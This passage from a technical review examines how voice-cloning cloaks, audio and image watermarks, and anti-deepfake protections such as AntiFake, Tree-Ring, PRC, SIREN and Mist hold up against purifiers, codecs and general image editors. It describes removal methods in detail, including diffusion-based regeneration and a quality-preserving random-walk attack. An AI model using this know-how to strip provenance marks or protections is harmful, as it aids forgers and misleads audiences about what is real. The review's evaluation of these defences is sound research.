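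An owner who counts on distortion for protection assumes that the cloner's tools will stay crude. Fan and colleagues found that using the spoken content as guidance reduced the distortion, and the verifiers then accepted 71.1% and 81.8% of the clones.

### Protections that are meant to survive

An owner who knows the purifier could try to compute a cloak that survives it. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC and one cloning system, and over 80% of the clones still passed Resemblyzer after their best purifier. But they only approximated the gradients through the purifier, using the same two shortcuts that had once made DiffPure and GDMP look robust, so the result is weak evidence that such a cloak is impossible. They say newer attacks on image purifiers might carry over to speech, although the calculation is heavier for sound. Six seconds of speech contain 96,000 values, about 30 times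 as many as a CIFAR-10 picture.

Other groups add the cloak at a different stage. *RoVo* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) encodes the recording with a neural audio codec, an autoencoder for sound, and alters the compressed numbers. The change then becomes part of the rebuilt speech instead of noise on top of it.

The RoVo paper tests RoVo and AntiFake against speech enhancement, ordinary software that cleans up noisy recordings. With SV2TTS to clone the voices and Resemblyzer to verify the speaker, AntiFake at first made 92.4% of clones fail and RoVo 84.9%. After the most damaging of four enhancers, those figures fell to 3.0% and 51.5%. Since 0.7% of clones failed without any cloak, AntiFake had lost nearly all its effect to software that wasn't designed to remove it. The result depends a good deal on the verifier, however. With ECAPA-TDNN, 49.1% of the clones from AntiFake-protected recordings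 still failed after the same enhancer.

In some tests, enhancement made RoVo look stronger. Against the cloning system YourTTS, its success rate rose from 70.7% to 96.3%. Kim and colleagues explain that the enhancer had badly distorted the speech. A purifier that distorts less might do better against RoVo, and they didn't try a diffusion model. In a listening test, only about half of the ratings described the RoVo-protected voice as similar to the original, which would be a problem for a podcaster or an actor.

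*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) protects recordings against cloners who fine-tune a model on them. It uses error-minimising noise, borrowed from work on unlearnable examples, and also steers the model towards producing noise instead of speech. A similarity score measures how closely the clone matches the speaker, and anything above 0.25 counts as a successful clone. Fine-tuning on clean recordings gave a score of 0.604, compared with 0.204 for protected ones. Running AudioPure on the protected recordings raised the score only to 0.227.

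An ordinary denoiser called DEMUCS raised the clone's similarity score to 0.284. That is above the threshold Zhang and colleagues set, although they still describe the clone as dissimilar. The clone was certainly poor, since a speech recogniser made errors on 57% of its words, compared with 24% for a clone from clean recordings. SafeSpeech therefore kept much of its effect in this test, but its claim to survive denoising is only partly true by its designers' own standard.

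SafeSpeech has some independent support. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 current cloning systems. After denoising with DEMUCS, the clones were in most cases still less natural and less like the speaker than clones made from clean recordings. The paper concludes that simple denoising is generally not enough to undo the protection, which leaves open what a stronger purifier would do.

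Xu's own cloak has a similar gap in its evidence, because Xu did not test it against diffusion models or learned speech enhancers. The cloak divides the recording into short moments and narrow frequency bands, estimates which changes louder sounds nearby would hide, and keeps most of the noise within that limit. When the cloning system FreeVC was used on cloaked recordings, 98.8% of clones failed verification, and at least 91.2% still failed after each of four simple operations such as resampling and filtering. But simple signal processing also did little against AntiFake in the tests by Fan and colleagues. Diffusion models and learned speech enhancers weakened AntiFake more.

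*SceneGuard* (2025) adds audible background sound that suits the setting, rather than noise that listeners aren't meant to notice. The rationale is that software cannot easily separate such sound from speech without damaging the speech. This is a reasonable idea for a recording made in a café, but developers train speech enhancers to separate speech from background sound.

### Audio watermarks in everyday processing

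Platforms compress the audio they carry, which may act as a purifier on watermarked synthetic speech even when no one is trying to remove the watermark. Designers have largely made watermarks robust to older formats such as MP3. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) cites bit error rates of at most 2.43% for the watermark WavMark after fairly low-quality MP3 compression.

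Neural codecs damage watermarks more. They round the compressed numbers to entries in a fixed table and regenerate the sound from those entries. *NeuMark* (2026) attributes the loss to this step, since a watermark that doesn't fit the structure the codec preserves is lost from the rebuilt sound. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) found that detection generally got worse as codecs compressed speech more tightly, even while sound quality stayed high. If platforms adopt such codecs to save bandwidth, they may erase watermarks by accident.

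Designers can train a watermark to better survive a codec they know. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, hid a 32-bit message in the compressed representation of a codec-like model. After the audio passed through the neural codec EnCodec, the decoder read 78.8% of the bits correctly, or about 25 of 32. An unmarked recording would match at least 25 bits by chance about once in a thousand times, so a detector limited to that false-alarm rate would miss many marked recordings. Including EnCodec in training raised the accuracy to between 95.6% and 97.1% but somewhat reduced sound quality.

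Watermarks can still fail on codecs that were not used in training. The watermark in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) was still detectable after one such codec but failed after another, TiCodec. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports promising results from training with two efficient codecs together, which also helped against codecs not used in training.

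The evidence on speech enhancement is less direct. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* lists denoisers among the tools that can greatly reduce watermark detection while preserving audio quality. In *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generative enhancers were highly destructive to watermarks. However, the researchers added noise to the recordings first, so their results may overstate the damage from cleaning up an ordinary recording.

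## Invisible watermarks and the proof that some can be removed

Neural codecs can erase an audio watermark by accident, and image generators do the same to many image watermarks. A theorem also shows that, with enough noise added to an image, no detector could find its watermark. The theorem is correct, but it probably guarantees little at the noise levels people use, so the evidence that most invisible watermarks can be removed still comes from experiments.

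### Embedding and reading a message

To watermark a picture, an operator starts with a message, such as a model's name or a user's account number. In the usual process, as Cao and colleagues describe it, software adds redundant bits to the message so that it can be recovered despite a few errors, then uses a secret key to turn the result into a pattern. The software embeds this pattern in the picture during or after generation.

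*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests four watermarks that are added to finished pictures. DwtDctSvd, the default in Stable Diffusion, uses conventional signal processing. It splits the picture's brightness into frequency components, divides these into blocks and hides the message in numbers that summarise each block. RivaGAN trains its networks against another network that learns to remove the mark. SSL uses a network that already recognises image features and adjusts the picture until the network's description of it contains the message. StegaStamp is trained on distorted pictures and can correct for small changes in perspective or cropping.

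To check a picture, the decoder extracts a string of bits and counts how many match the message. For a 32-bit message, Zhao and colleagues required 23 matches. If each bit read from an unmarked picture has an even chance of matching, the probability of getting at least 23 is

Σ C(32, i) / 2³² ≈ 0.010, with i running from 23 to 32

where C(32, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 32. So the false-alarm rate is about 1%, and the decoder can misread up to nine bits of a marked picture. A threshold of 22 would raise the rate to 2.5%.

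The even chance is a safe assumption if the operator draws a new random message for each picture, because a random string matches any other string in about half its places, whatever the decoder tends to output. The assumption may fail if the operator puts the same message on every picture, because the decoder might often output something close to that message even when a picture has no watermark. Only a test on many unmarked pictures would reveal this.

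### The regeneration theorem

Zhao and colleagues describe a general form of the procedure that DiffPure uses:

x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + σ · ε)

Here x_w is the watermarked picture, and φ converts it into the representation the purifier works in. This conversion can be a latent-space encoder, or it can leave the pixels unchanged. The noise ε has a standard size, σ sets its strength, and A is the model that redraws the picture.

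Suppose the operator sets the detector's false-alarm rate to e. According to the theorem, the share of marked pictures that it misses after this treatment is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − e) − LΔ/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Δ is the length of the mark, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the picture. The representations that φ produces for the marked and unmarked pictures are at most L times Δ apart. If φ leaves the pixels unchanged, L is 1.

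The proof favours the detector by assuming that it knows both the unmarked picture and the exact mark, and only has to decide whether the noisy representation came from the marked or the unmarked picture. Only noise along the line joining the two original representations helps hide the answer, because the two cases look the same in every other direction. Along that line, in units of σ, the detector must tell a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on LΔ/σ. Redrawing the picture uses only the noisy representation, so it cannot make the detector's task easier.

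Zhao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, which puts the centres of the two curves 0.86 apart. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, and about 93% of the second curve lies below it, so even a perfect detector would miss at least that share of the marks. If the mark were four times as long and the noise stayed the same, the centre of the second curve would move to 3.45 and the minimum miss rate would fall to about 13%.

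(The proof in the appendix divides the distance by σ² where the theorem has σ. The theorem is right, because rescaling the noise to standard size divides the distance by σ.)

A companion theorem covers the quality of the result. Suppose that the model, given a noisy copy of the *unmarked* picture, brings it within some distance of the original, except with a small probability δ. Given a noisy copy of the marked picture, it will get equally close to the unmarked original, except with a probability of at most

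e^(L²Δ²/σ²) · √δ

where e is now the usual constant, 2.718. In the example above, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would rise to no more than about 2%. But this only compares the result with what the model would achieve on an unmarked picture under the same noise. If the noise is so strong that the model can't recover an unmarked picture either, the theorem still holds and the result is useless.

### How much noise the guarantee needs

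Since Δ adds up the changes over the whole picture, it is large even when the mark is faint. Photographs with the DwtDctSvd mark had an average PSNR of 39.4 decibels, which means that a typical value moved by about 1% of the brightness range. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this gives

Δ = √786,432 · 0.0107 ≈ 9.5

For a purifier that works on pixels, the 93% guarantee then requires σ to be about 11, which means adding random noise to every value with a typical size of eleven times the range from black to white. Averaged over a block of 64 by 64 pixels, the noise would still be 0.17 of that range, so a model could recover little more than the rough distribution of light and dark.

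The main experiments with a diffusion model used Stable Diffusion's latent space and values of σ between 0.10 and 0.57. An appendix defines σ as √((1 − α)/α), where α is again the share of the picture in the noisy mixture, so the strongest setting leaves α at about 0.75. If L is 1, the 93% guarantee needs a σ of 11, which would push α below 0.01, close to pure noise. In that case the experiments used at most about a twentieth of the noise needed, and at that level the theorem guarantees practically nothing.

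The guarantee could still apply if the encoder shrinks the mark enough. Zhao and colleagues report that it shrinks marks substantially, and they explain this with a simplified encoder that projects the picture onto fewer dimensions. In this model, a random pattern shrinks with the square root of the share of dimensions that remain, so going from 786,432 values to 16,384 would make L about 0.14. The theorem would then guarantee that a detector misses 47% of marks at the strongest setting, but only 4% when σ is 0.34. Guaranteeing the full 93% at the strongest setting would require an L of about 0.05.

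The paper's illustration doesn't resolve this. It uses 500 marked photographs with L = 1, and the DwtDctSvd detector did even worse than the theorem requires. But the paper gives the noise in that test only as a multiple of Δ. If the noise was within the range of the main experiments, Δ was at most 0.49, far below the length of a 39-decibel mark in an ordinary photograph.

Where the theorem applies, an operator gains nothing by improving the detector. In other cases, redrawing may leave some trace of the mark, and a decoder trained on redrawn pictures might learn to read it.

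### What happened to four watermarks

For the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues marked 500 photographs and 500 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then redrew the marked images with the same version of Stable Diffusion or with one of two autoencoders built for image compression. The table shows how many bits had to match to count as a detection, the average PSNR of the marked photographs and the outcome. Δ is calculated from the PSNR, assuming images of 512 by 512 pixels.

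| Watermark | Matching bits required | PSNR of marked photographs | Δ | After redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | 23 of 32 | 39.4 dB | 9.5 | over 99% removed |
| RivaGAN | 23 of 32 | 40.6 dB | 8.3 | over 99% removed |
| SSL | 23 of 32 | 41.8 dB | 7.2 | over 99% removed |
| StegaStamp | 59 of 96 | 28.5 dB | 33 | removed only by the diffusion model with heavy noise |

StegaStamp's mark is about three and a half times as long as DwtDctSvd's, so its greater resistance agrees with the theorem, at least in direction. The trade-off is a slight blur that people can see. Its detection threshold was also a little more lenient, since an unmarked picture would match at least 59 of 96 bits by chance about 1.6% of the time.

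The autoencoders are the best evidence that these marks disappear for reasons outside the theorem. The theorem doesn't strictly cover autoencoders, because the noise they add depends on the picture. Zhao and colleagues added no further noise, yet the autoencoders removed three of the four marks almost completely, so compression alone seems to be enough.

Studies disagree about how much redrawing degrades a picture. Zhao and colleagues removed 98% of RivaGAN marks while keeping the pictures above 30 decibels. *MetaSeal* (2025), which hides a scannable signature in the picture, also lost its mark to diffusion-based redrawing, but the redrawn picture scored 23.2 decibels, compared with 35.6 for the marked one. The MetaSeal paper argues that this loss of quality makes removal less worthwhile. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) makes the same argument about a watermark meant to survive when someone turns a still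 picture into a video. Under heavy noise, its decoder read fewer than 80% of the bits correctly, but the noise also spoiled the picture.

This reply is fair for watermarks that only heavy noise can remove, such as StegaStamp, but it is weaker as a general defence. PSNR also falls when harmless details move, and someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph has no reason to care about those changes.

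Pictures online may also go through several generative models in turn. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) analyses this in a simplified setting, where each pass multiplies the signal by a factor β below 1 and adds fresh noise. After n passes, βⁿ of the original signal remains, so if β is 0.9, about 35% is left after ten passes. For a message of a given length, the paper calculates the largest number of passes the mark can survive. This calculation assumes one standard kind of redrawing, and a different sequence of passes could do more damage.

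### Marks in the starting noise

Zhao and colleagues recommend semantic watermarks as the alternative and tested one, Tree-Ring. Tree-Ring places a pattern of rings among the frequency components of the random noise the generator starts from. To look for the mark, the operator runs the diffusion process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then checks that estimate for the rings. The pattern uses rings because rotating a picture also rotates its frequency components, and a rotated ring looks the same.

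Tree-Ring survived all eight treatments in the test, including the diffusion model and both autoencoders. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found at least 99.4% of the marks. However, the test used the diffusion model at only one, fairly moderate noise level, and StegaStamp also survived until the noise became heavy. *FeatMark* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for pictures of faces. The accuracy of Tree-Ring readings fell by 0.21 after diffusion-based redrawing and by 0.09 after an autoencoder.

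The regeneration theorem is weak for such a mark because Δ is so large. A generator that starts from different noise produces a different picture, perhaps with the same astronaut and horse in other positions. If the values in the two pictures typically differ by 0.2, Δ is about 177, compared with 9.5 for DwtDctSvd. Zhao and colleagues therefore call Tree-Ring a visible watermark. The term is correct by their definition but a little misleading, because people never see the unmarked version and nothing in the marked picture looks wrong to them.

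Gaussian Shading also marks the starting noise, but leaves no pattern in it. Every number in the noise is either positive or negative, and the software uses encrypted message bits to choose the signs. Encrypted bits look like coin flips, so the noise keeps its usual distribution and the pictures are as good and as varied as unmarked ones. The software repeats each bit in many places. The detector estimates the starting noise, reads the signs and takes a majority vote for each bit.

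PRC uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code to choose the signs of the starting noise values. Nobody with realistic computing power can tell these signs from random ones without the key, even after collecting many marked pictures. A decoder with the key can recognise the code even after redrawing flips many of the signs, but only up to a limit. FLUX evidently exceeded that limit in the test by Pleimling and colleagues, where it cut PRC's detection rate to about 26%. A mark in the starting noise is therefore harder to remove than a faint pattern in the pixels, but some purifiers can still remove it.

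A photographer can't add one of these marks to an existing photograph, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the mark out.

### Marks in gradual changes

VINE marks finished pictures, but it puts more of the mark into changes that vary slowly across the picture. Its designers observed that image editors mostly destroy fine patterns, much as blurring does. Training on the output of real editors would be slow, so they trained the watermark on blurred pictures instead. They also built the encoder from a pretrained image generator, which helps it fit the mark to the picture.

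The theorem explains the part of the benefit that comes from the encoder, φ. In Zhao and colleagues' example, φ drops all the fine detail, so L is close to zero for a mark in the fine detail but stays close to 1 for a gradual one. Random noise hides gradual and fine marks of the same length equally well from a detector that has the pattern, because the detector can average over the whole picture in either case. The model that redraws the picture adds to the benefit by keeping soft changes of light, as DiffPure did with low-frequency perturbations.

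A designer could also try to make L larger than 1. A mark computed to exploit an encoder's weaknesses would grow when the image is encoded into latent space, as a protective cloak does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a mark would better withstand purifiers that use the encoder. It would have no advantage against a purifier that works on pixels.

### FeatMark's visible feature

FeatMark protects a person or artist whose pictures someone may use to fine-tune an image generator. It tries to make every forgery contain a small feature that identifies it as a forgery, such as a beard or a slight change to the foliage in a painting, but it doesn't try to stop the forger.

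The software chooses a suitable feature from a prepared collection and edits it into private copies of the owner's pictures. It then computes a cloak that makes the original pictures resemble the edited copies to an image encoder, much as Glaze makes an artwork resemble another style. The owner publishes the cloaked originals. If a forger trains a model on them, the model draws the person with the feature. The owner then checks suspicious pictures with a private reader, which tries to extract a 48-bit message.

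For forgeries of faces in one collection, the reader got 98% of the bits right when the forger had trained on protected pictures and 3% when the forger had trained on the originals. Random guessing would match about half the bits, but Li and colleagues trained the reader to output the message for marked pictures and its exact opposite, bit by bit, for clean ones. The 48 bits are in effect a single yes-or-no answer about whether the feature is present, so the calculation behind the 23-of-32 rule, which treats each bit as separate evidence, doesn't apply. An unrelated picture that happens to show the same feature, such as a beard, might score as high as a real forgery, and many such pictures would have to be tested to find the false-alarm rate.

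Redrawing the forgeries lowered the reader's accuracy more when the forger tried harder. In the standard tests, diffusion models, autoencoders and a tool built to remove watermarks lowered it by at most 0.02, as one would expect, since a beard is not the kind of noise that purifiers remove. In one set of these tests, the purifiers lowered the accuracy of DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN by 0.35 to 0.47. Li and colleagues also tried two stronger forms of diffusion redrawing. In one, the forger used the strongest setting that kept the picture similar enough, and in the other the forger also used the reader's output as feedback. These lowered the accuracy by 0.20 to 0.22, so the reader still got about three-quarters of the bits right. Cropping did more harm because it can cut off the feature. It lowered accuracy to 75% for one collection of faces, 31% for another and 26% for paintings.

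The published pictures are more vulnerable because they carry only a cloak. When the forger added noise and upscaled them before training, accuracy fell by 0.20 to 0.23 in the basic test. That was still enough to clearly separate protected from unprotected pictures, although the same treatment had almost defeated Glaze in the study by Hönig and colleagues. The cloak's strength may explain the difference. FeatMark's default budget is 0.10, which would be about 25/255 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, three times the common limit. At a tenth of that budget, the reader got only 25% of the bits right.

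Li and colleagues also tested FeatMark against forgers who know how it works. A forger who guessed the feature and edited it out lowered the accuracy by only 0.02. Another made several versions of each forgery, kept the one with the lowest score and repeated this three times, which lowered the accuracy to 72%. This second attack assumes the forger has access to the private reader's scores. Li and colleagues also report that the repeated selection visibly reduced quality, but they measure the drop from a baseline given elsewhere in the paper for unprotected forgeries. The drop is about half as large when measured from FeatMark's own figure.

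When eight clean pictures were added to four cloaked ones, forgeries from protected pictures still scored 99%, but the score for the unmarked comparison rose from 3% to 79%, so the detector could no longer reliably tell the two apart. This matters because most people already have unprotected photographs online. Li and colleagues also concede that a forger who learns the exact feature can discard or edit the pictures that show it.

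People can see the feature if they know what to look for. In a study with 49 participants, FeatMark's forgeries looked about as realistic as ordinary ones. But when asked which picture better matched a named edit, participants picked the FeatMark one 78% to 83% of the time.

### Is every strong watermark removable?

The regeneration theorem doesn't always apply to longer or more meaningful marks. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that a sufficiently persistent attacker can remove any mark. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes. They claim that strong watermarks are impossible, even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the watermarking method.

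The argument works because the attacker doesn't need to keep the original picture and can accept any unmarked picture that answers the same request equally well. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the result depends on the tool that makes the changes and no longer on the original picture. Because that tool doesn't use the secret key, the detector will flag the result about as often as it flags any unrelated picture, which is its false-alarm rate.

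This requires a low false-alarm rate, which ensures that most good pictures are unmarked. Nobody disputes that premise, because a detector that flags many unmarked pictures is useless. The other premises are more doubtful.

The attacker has to be able to judge quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a piece of work is usually no harder than producing it, so a model that can draw a good picture should be able to recognise one. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested this for text by comparing automatic judges with people who were asked whether edited texts were as good as the originals. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored 77% overall, and errors of this size add up over hundreds of steps. But the errors came from particular models, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better ones could make the attack work. Models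 have improved a great deal since then.

The attacker also needs a way to make small changes that have some chance of preserving quality. This is a reasonable assumption for pictures, because an ordinary image model can redraw a small patch. The chance doesn't have to be high, since the attacker can reject the failures and try again.

The most doubtful premise is that these changes can lead from any good output to any other in a reasonable number of steps without passing through bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues ask how a story could turn from *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one edit at a time if every version in between has to be a good story. Some good outputs may have no such path between them. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs variety, because a request with only one good answer leaves no room to hide a signal. Their reply shows that there must be many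 good answers, but not that small steps connect them.

If all the premises hold, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − ε)/2

where ε is the false-alarm rate. The number of attempted changes grows with t/p, where t is the number of steps it takes to forget the starting point and p is the chance that a change preserves quality. The factor of one half appears because this version assumes connected outputs only above the median quality. With the assumption extended to nearly all outputs, the probability approaches 1 − ε. The theorem doesn't say how large t is, and if it is astronomically large, the attack is possible only on paper.

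Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether t is small enough in practice. They took two texts written for the same request, edited one of them up to a thousand times and asked language models which of the two the edited version had come from. The models identified the correct text in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed a stronger model, so the edits had not removed every trace of the original.

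This is good evidence against the premise, but an attacker doesn't have to satisfy it, because a text can lose its watermark while keeping its plot. On average, the attacks removed 26% of the watermarks, or about 10% after people rejected the texts that had become worse. Results varied widely between combinations of watermark and attack. Rewriting one sentence at a time defeated a watermark called SIR in 75% of cases, or 49% after the human check, while swapping single words never defeated another called Adaptive. The human check was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts per combination.

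All of this concerns text, but Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on pictures, using DwtDct-type marks and Stable Signature, which builds the mark into the generator's decoder. They redrew small patches and kept only changes that a quality model approved. The average p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the mark at least as well, rose from well below 0.0001 to 0.21 for DwtDct-type marks and to 0.06 for Stable Signature. GPT-4 judged the pictures to be only slightly worse. The average of 0.06 suggests that some Stable Signature marks may still have been detectable. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary, partly because the model that redrew the patches wasn't much weaker than the ones that had made the pictures. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model could generate a new picture instead.

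The test didn't include a mark placed in the starting noise, such as Tree-Ring. The argument matters most for these marks, because regeneration already removes faint patterns with less effort. To remove a Tree-Ring mark this way, an attacker might have to alter the picture enough to change its layout. That would be fine for someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood, but not for someone who needs a particular picture, such as an artwork to resell without its mark.

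## General-purpose image editors as purifiers

Asking an image editor to clean up a picture may also remove a protective signal hidden in it. In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving protected pictures to unmodified image models with a plain request to clean them, as someone unaware of the protection might.

### Eight case studies

The researchers used four open diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These have between 0.9 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers also used GPT-4o's image generator, a commercial service of unknown size, but to save money they ran it only on selected pictures.

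They had counted more than 30 papers on such protections at leading venues since 2024, too many to test them all. They chose six protections, some of them older, that had performed well, served different purposes and had public code or data. Four of the eight case studies measure how much of a protection survives. The other four compare the editors with tools built to strip protections. The editors mostly outperformed these tools, although one tool did much better against Tree-Ring when it also cropped the pictures.

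The table shows the main result for each protection. A high figure after editing is bad for the owner in the first two rows and good in the others. The last column gives the result of a simpler treatment, if the study included one that worked.

| Protection | Measure | Before | After | Editor | Simpler treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces matched to the right person | 0% | 77.8% | Stable Diffusion 3 | 63.2% (blurring) |
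| Mist | Copies with the right style among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% | FLUX | – |
| PRC | Marks detected | 100% | 25.8% | FLUX | 31.2% (compression autoencoder) |
| SIREN | Tests that traced the training data | 100% | 1.6% | FLUX | 59.1% (compression autoencoder) |
| VINE | Marks detected | 100% | 87.8% | FLUX | 6.6% (very mild cropping) |
| Tree-Ring | Marks detected | 100% | 68.1% | GPT-4o | – |

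The three watermark rows use different false-alarm thresholds: one in 100,000 for PRC, one in 1,000 for VINE and one in 100 for Tree-Ring. The test for PRC was therefore by far the hardest. Bimal Viswanath, who co-led the study, calls the ease of removal a surprise in a UT San Antonio news article.

### The UnGANable portraits

The deepfake software that UnGANable disrupts begins its search at a random code z and adjusts the code until the GAN, G, draws something close to the photograph x:

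minimise V(G(z), x) + M(G(z), x)

where V is a neural network's estimate of the visible difference and M is the average squared difference between pixel values. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *UnGANable*, describe several versions of the cloak. In the one that Pleimling and colleagues tested, the owner doesn't know which GAN the software uses. The owner takes a public image-recognition network F instead and looks for a picture x̂ that does the following:

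maximise D(F(x̂), F(x)), with no value changed by more than the budget

where D measures how far apart the network's descriptions of the two pictures are. The search then tends to settle on the code for a different face.

The starting figure is 0% because the researchers kept only portraits on which the cloak worked. They had cloaked 500, and their percentages imply that they kept 234, so the cloak had failed on more than half before any editing. The search also starts from a random point, so a second attempt on the same cloaked portrait might succeed where the first failed. Some of the 77.8% could come from running the search again, and repeating it without a purifier would show how much.

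All the portraits were also GAN-generated, and codes are easier to find for such pictures than for photographs. UnGANable reports that, at the largest budget tested on both, the software matched 47% of cloaked generated portraits but only 7% of cloaked real ones. The paper calls blurring only slightly effective on real photographs, whereas blurring brought back 63% of the generated portraits here. Editors might also do less well on real photographs, which are what people want to protect.

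Pleimling and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 52 portraits that Stable Diffusion 3 had failed to restore, and it restored only two. Software that rates the quality of face pictures scored GPT-4o's versions above the untouched originals (0.64 against 0.54), so GPT-4o seems to have improved the faces without recovering the likeness.

### Three watermarks

FLUX left 129 of the 500 PRC marks detectable. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the 100 pictures with the clearest remaining marks, and only one mark survived, which lowered the combined detection rate to 6%. An autoencoder built for image compression, which can't understand editing requests, also removed most of the marks. It left 31% detectable, but its pictures were blurrier.

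VINE survived the editors much better, which supports its designers' decision to put more of the mark into gradual changes, which editors tend to keep. But it failed after cropping so slight that few viewers would notice. Pleimling and colleagues attribute the failure to VINE concentrating its changes along the edges of the picture, where some are visible. However, they also resized the cropped pictures, which shifts the rest of the pattern slightly and might also make the decoder fail. Covering the edges without cropping would show which explanation is right.

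The Tree-Ring figure comes from 91 pictures, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. GPT-4o's safety filter wrongly blocked another nine. The threshold is also uncertain, because the researchers set it so that only one unmarked picture would trigger a false alarm. Some of GPT-4o's versions differed visibly from the originals. For example, it slightly changed a picture of a white tiger wearing a crown. The new version would work as an illustration, but not for someone who wanted to resell the original.

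### SIREN and the marks a model has to learn

SIREN is for owners who allow some uses of their pictures but want to know if someone trains a commercial model on them. It adds a faint coating that should reappear in the images the trained model generates. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, first show that ordinary watermarks don't reappear this way. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on watermarked photographs of a dog, it could generate good pictures of the dog within 200 training steps, but the watermark decoders read only about half the bits in those pictures correctly, no better than guessing.

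An earlier method linked a hidden pattern to a rare word in the captions. The pattern appeared in 92% to 100% of generated pictures when the model trained on the owner's captions, but in only 4% to 15% when it trained on new captions written by software.

The SIREN paper attributes both failures to the model's earlier training. The model can already generate ordinary pictures, so during fine-tuning it doesn't learn details unrelated to the new subject. SIREN therefore computes a coating that makes each picture fit its caption better in the diffusion model's internal representation, so that the model learns the coating as part of the subject. The owner checks a suspect model by running a statistical test on a sample of the pictures it generates.

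Pleimling and colleagues coated 819 pictures of Pokémon characters, cleaned them with an image editor, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and generated 1,000 new pictures. They then ran the tracing test 10,000 times, each time on a sample of 30 generated pictures. The test always traced the training data when the coated pictures had not been cleaned, and did so in 1.6% of runs after cleaning with FLUX. The coating may not have gone completely, because the test used a strict significance level of one in a billion, and an owner who can collect more than 30 pictures from the model might still find a weaker trace.

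### Mist and two tests of copying

The Mist result comes from 19 paintings by Van Gogh. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the cleaned paintings, generated 1,000 pictures and had software guess each one's style from a list of 40. Van Gogh's style, post-impressionism, was among the top three guesses for 74.6% of the pictures but the first guess for only 4.1%. The comparison includes no pictures generated after fine-tuning on unprotected paintings, so it can't show how much of the lost ability to copy his style the cleaning restored. Van Gogh is also an easy case because the model had already learned his style, the same reason the Glaze team gave.

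In another test, the researchers protected photographs of cats with Mist, then taught an image model to depict the subject from five photographs at a time, with and without cleaning them first. Fifteen people compared the model's pictures with ones it made after learning from unprotected photographs, using 20 pairs for each treatment. They judged the picture based on unprotected photographs less noisy in every pair when the protected photographs had not been cleaned, in 95% of pairs when FLUX had cleaned them, and in only 8% when GPT-4o had.

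People preferred the pictures made from GPT-4o's cleaned photographs to those made from the untouched originals. An editor that sharpens and brightens photographs could produce this result whether or not it removes a cloak, so people's preferences are a poor measure of purification. Mist also had little effect on the subject of the pictures. When the Mist-protected photographs weren't cleaned, the judges thought the picture from unprotected photographs looked more like a cat in only 38% of pairs.

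### How much the researchers adjusted

Pleimling and colleagues used the same models against every protection, but they tried eight wordings of the request each time and reported the best result. The method was therefore not the same for every protection, although they present it that way. Across the eight wordings, Stable Diffusion 3 restored between 63.7% and 77.8% of the UnGANable portraits, and the average of 68.6% was not much better than blurring.

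They also chose how much noise the open models added, and this mattered more. At the lowest of three noise levels, FLUX left 98.2% of PRC marks detectable, and its pictures scored 32.4 decibels against the marked ones. At the middle level, which the table uses, 25.8% of marks remained detectable and the pictures scored 28.0 decibels. At the highest level, the figures were 0.2% and 25.9 decibels. The researchers picked a level for each protection by checking the results, which for a watermark requires access to the detector. Someone without that access would have to guess how much noise was enough.

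The open models can also redraw a picture without a written request. FLUX then left 42% of PRC marks detectable, compared with 26% when it was given a request, and the SIREN test succeeded in 47% of cases, compared with 1.6%. But the researchers had also switched off the mechanism that makes a model follow requests more closely, so the missing request alone may not explain the difference. SDXL did better against UnGANable without a request, restoring 74.8% of the portraits instead of 63.7%.

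### Building the editor into the protection

Pleimling and colleagues also took the owner's side and tried to compute protections that would survive an editor. For UnGANable, they included SDXL, written R here, in the calculation of the cloak:

maximise D(F(R(x̂)), F(x)), with no value of R(x̂) further from x than the budget allows

The test used 17 portraits that SDXL had previously restored. The deepfake software still matched 14 of them after cleaning, so three kept their protection. With so few portraits, the true share that keeps its protection could be anywhere between about 4% and 43%.

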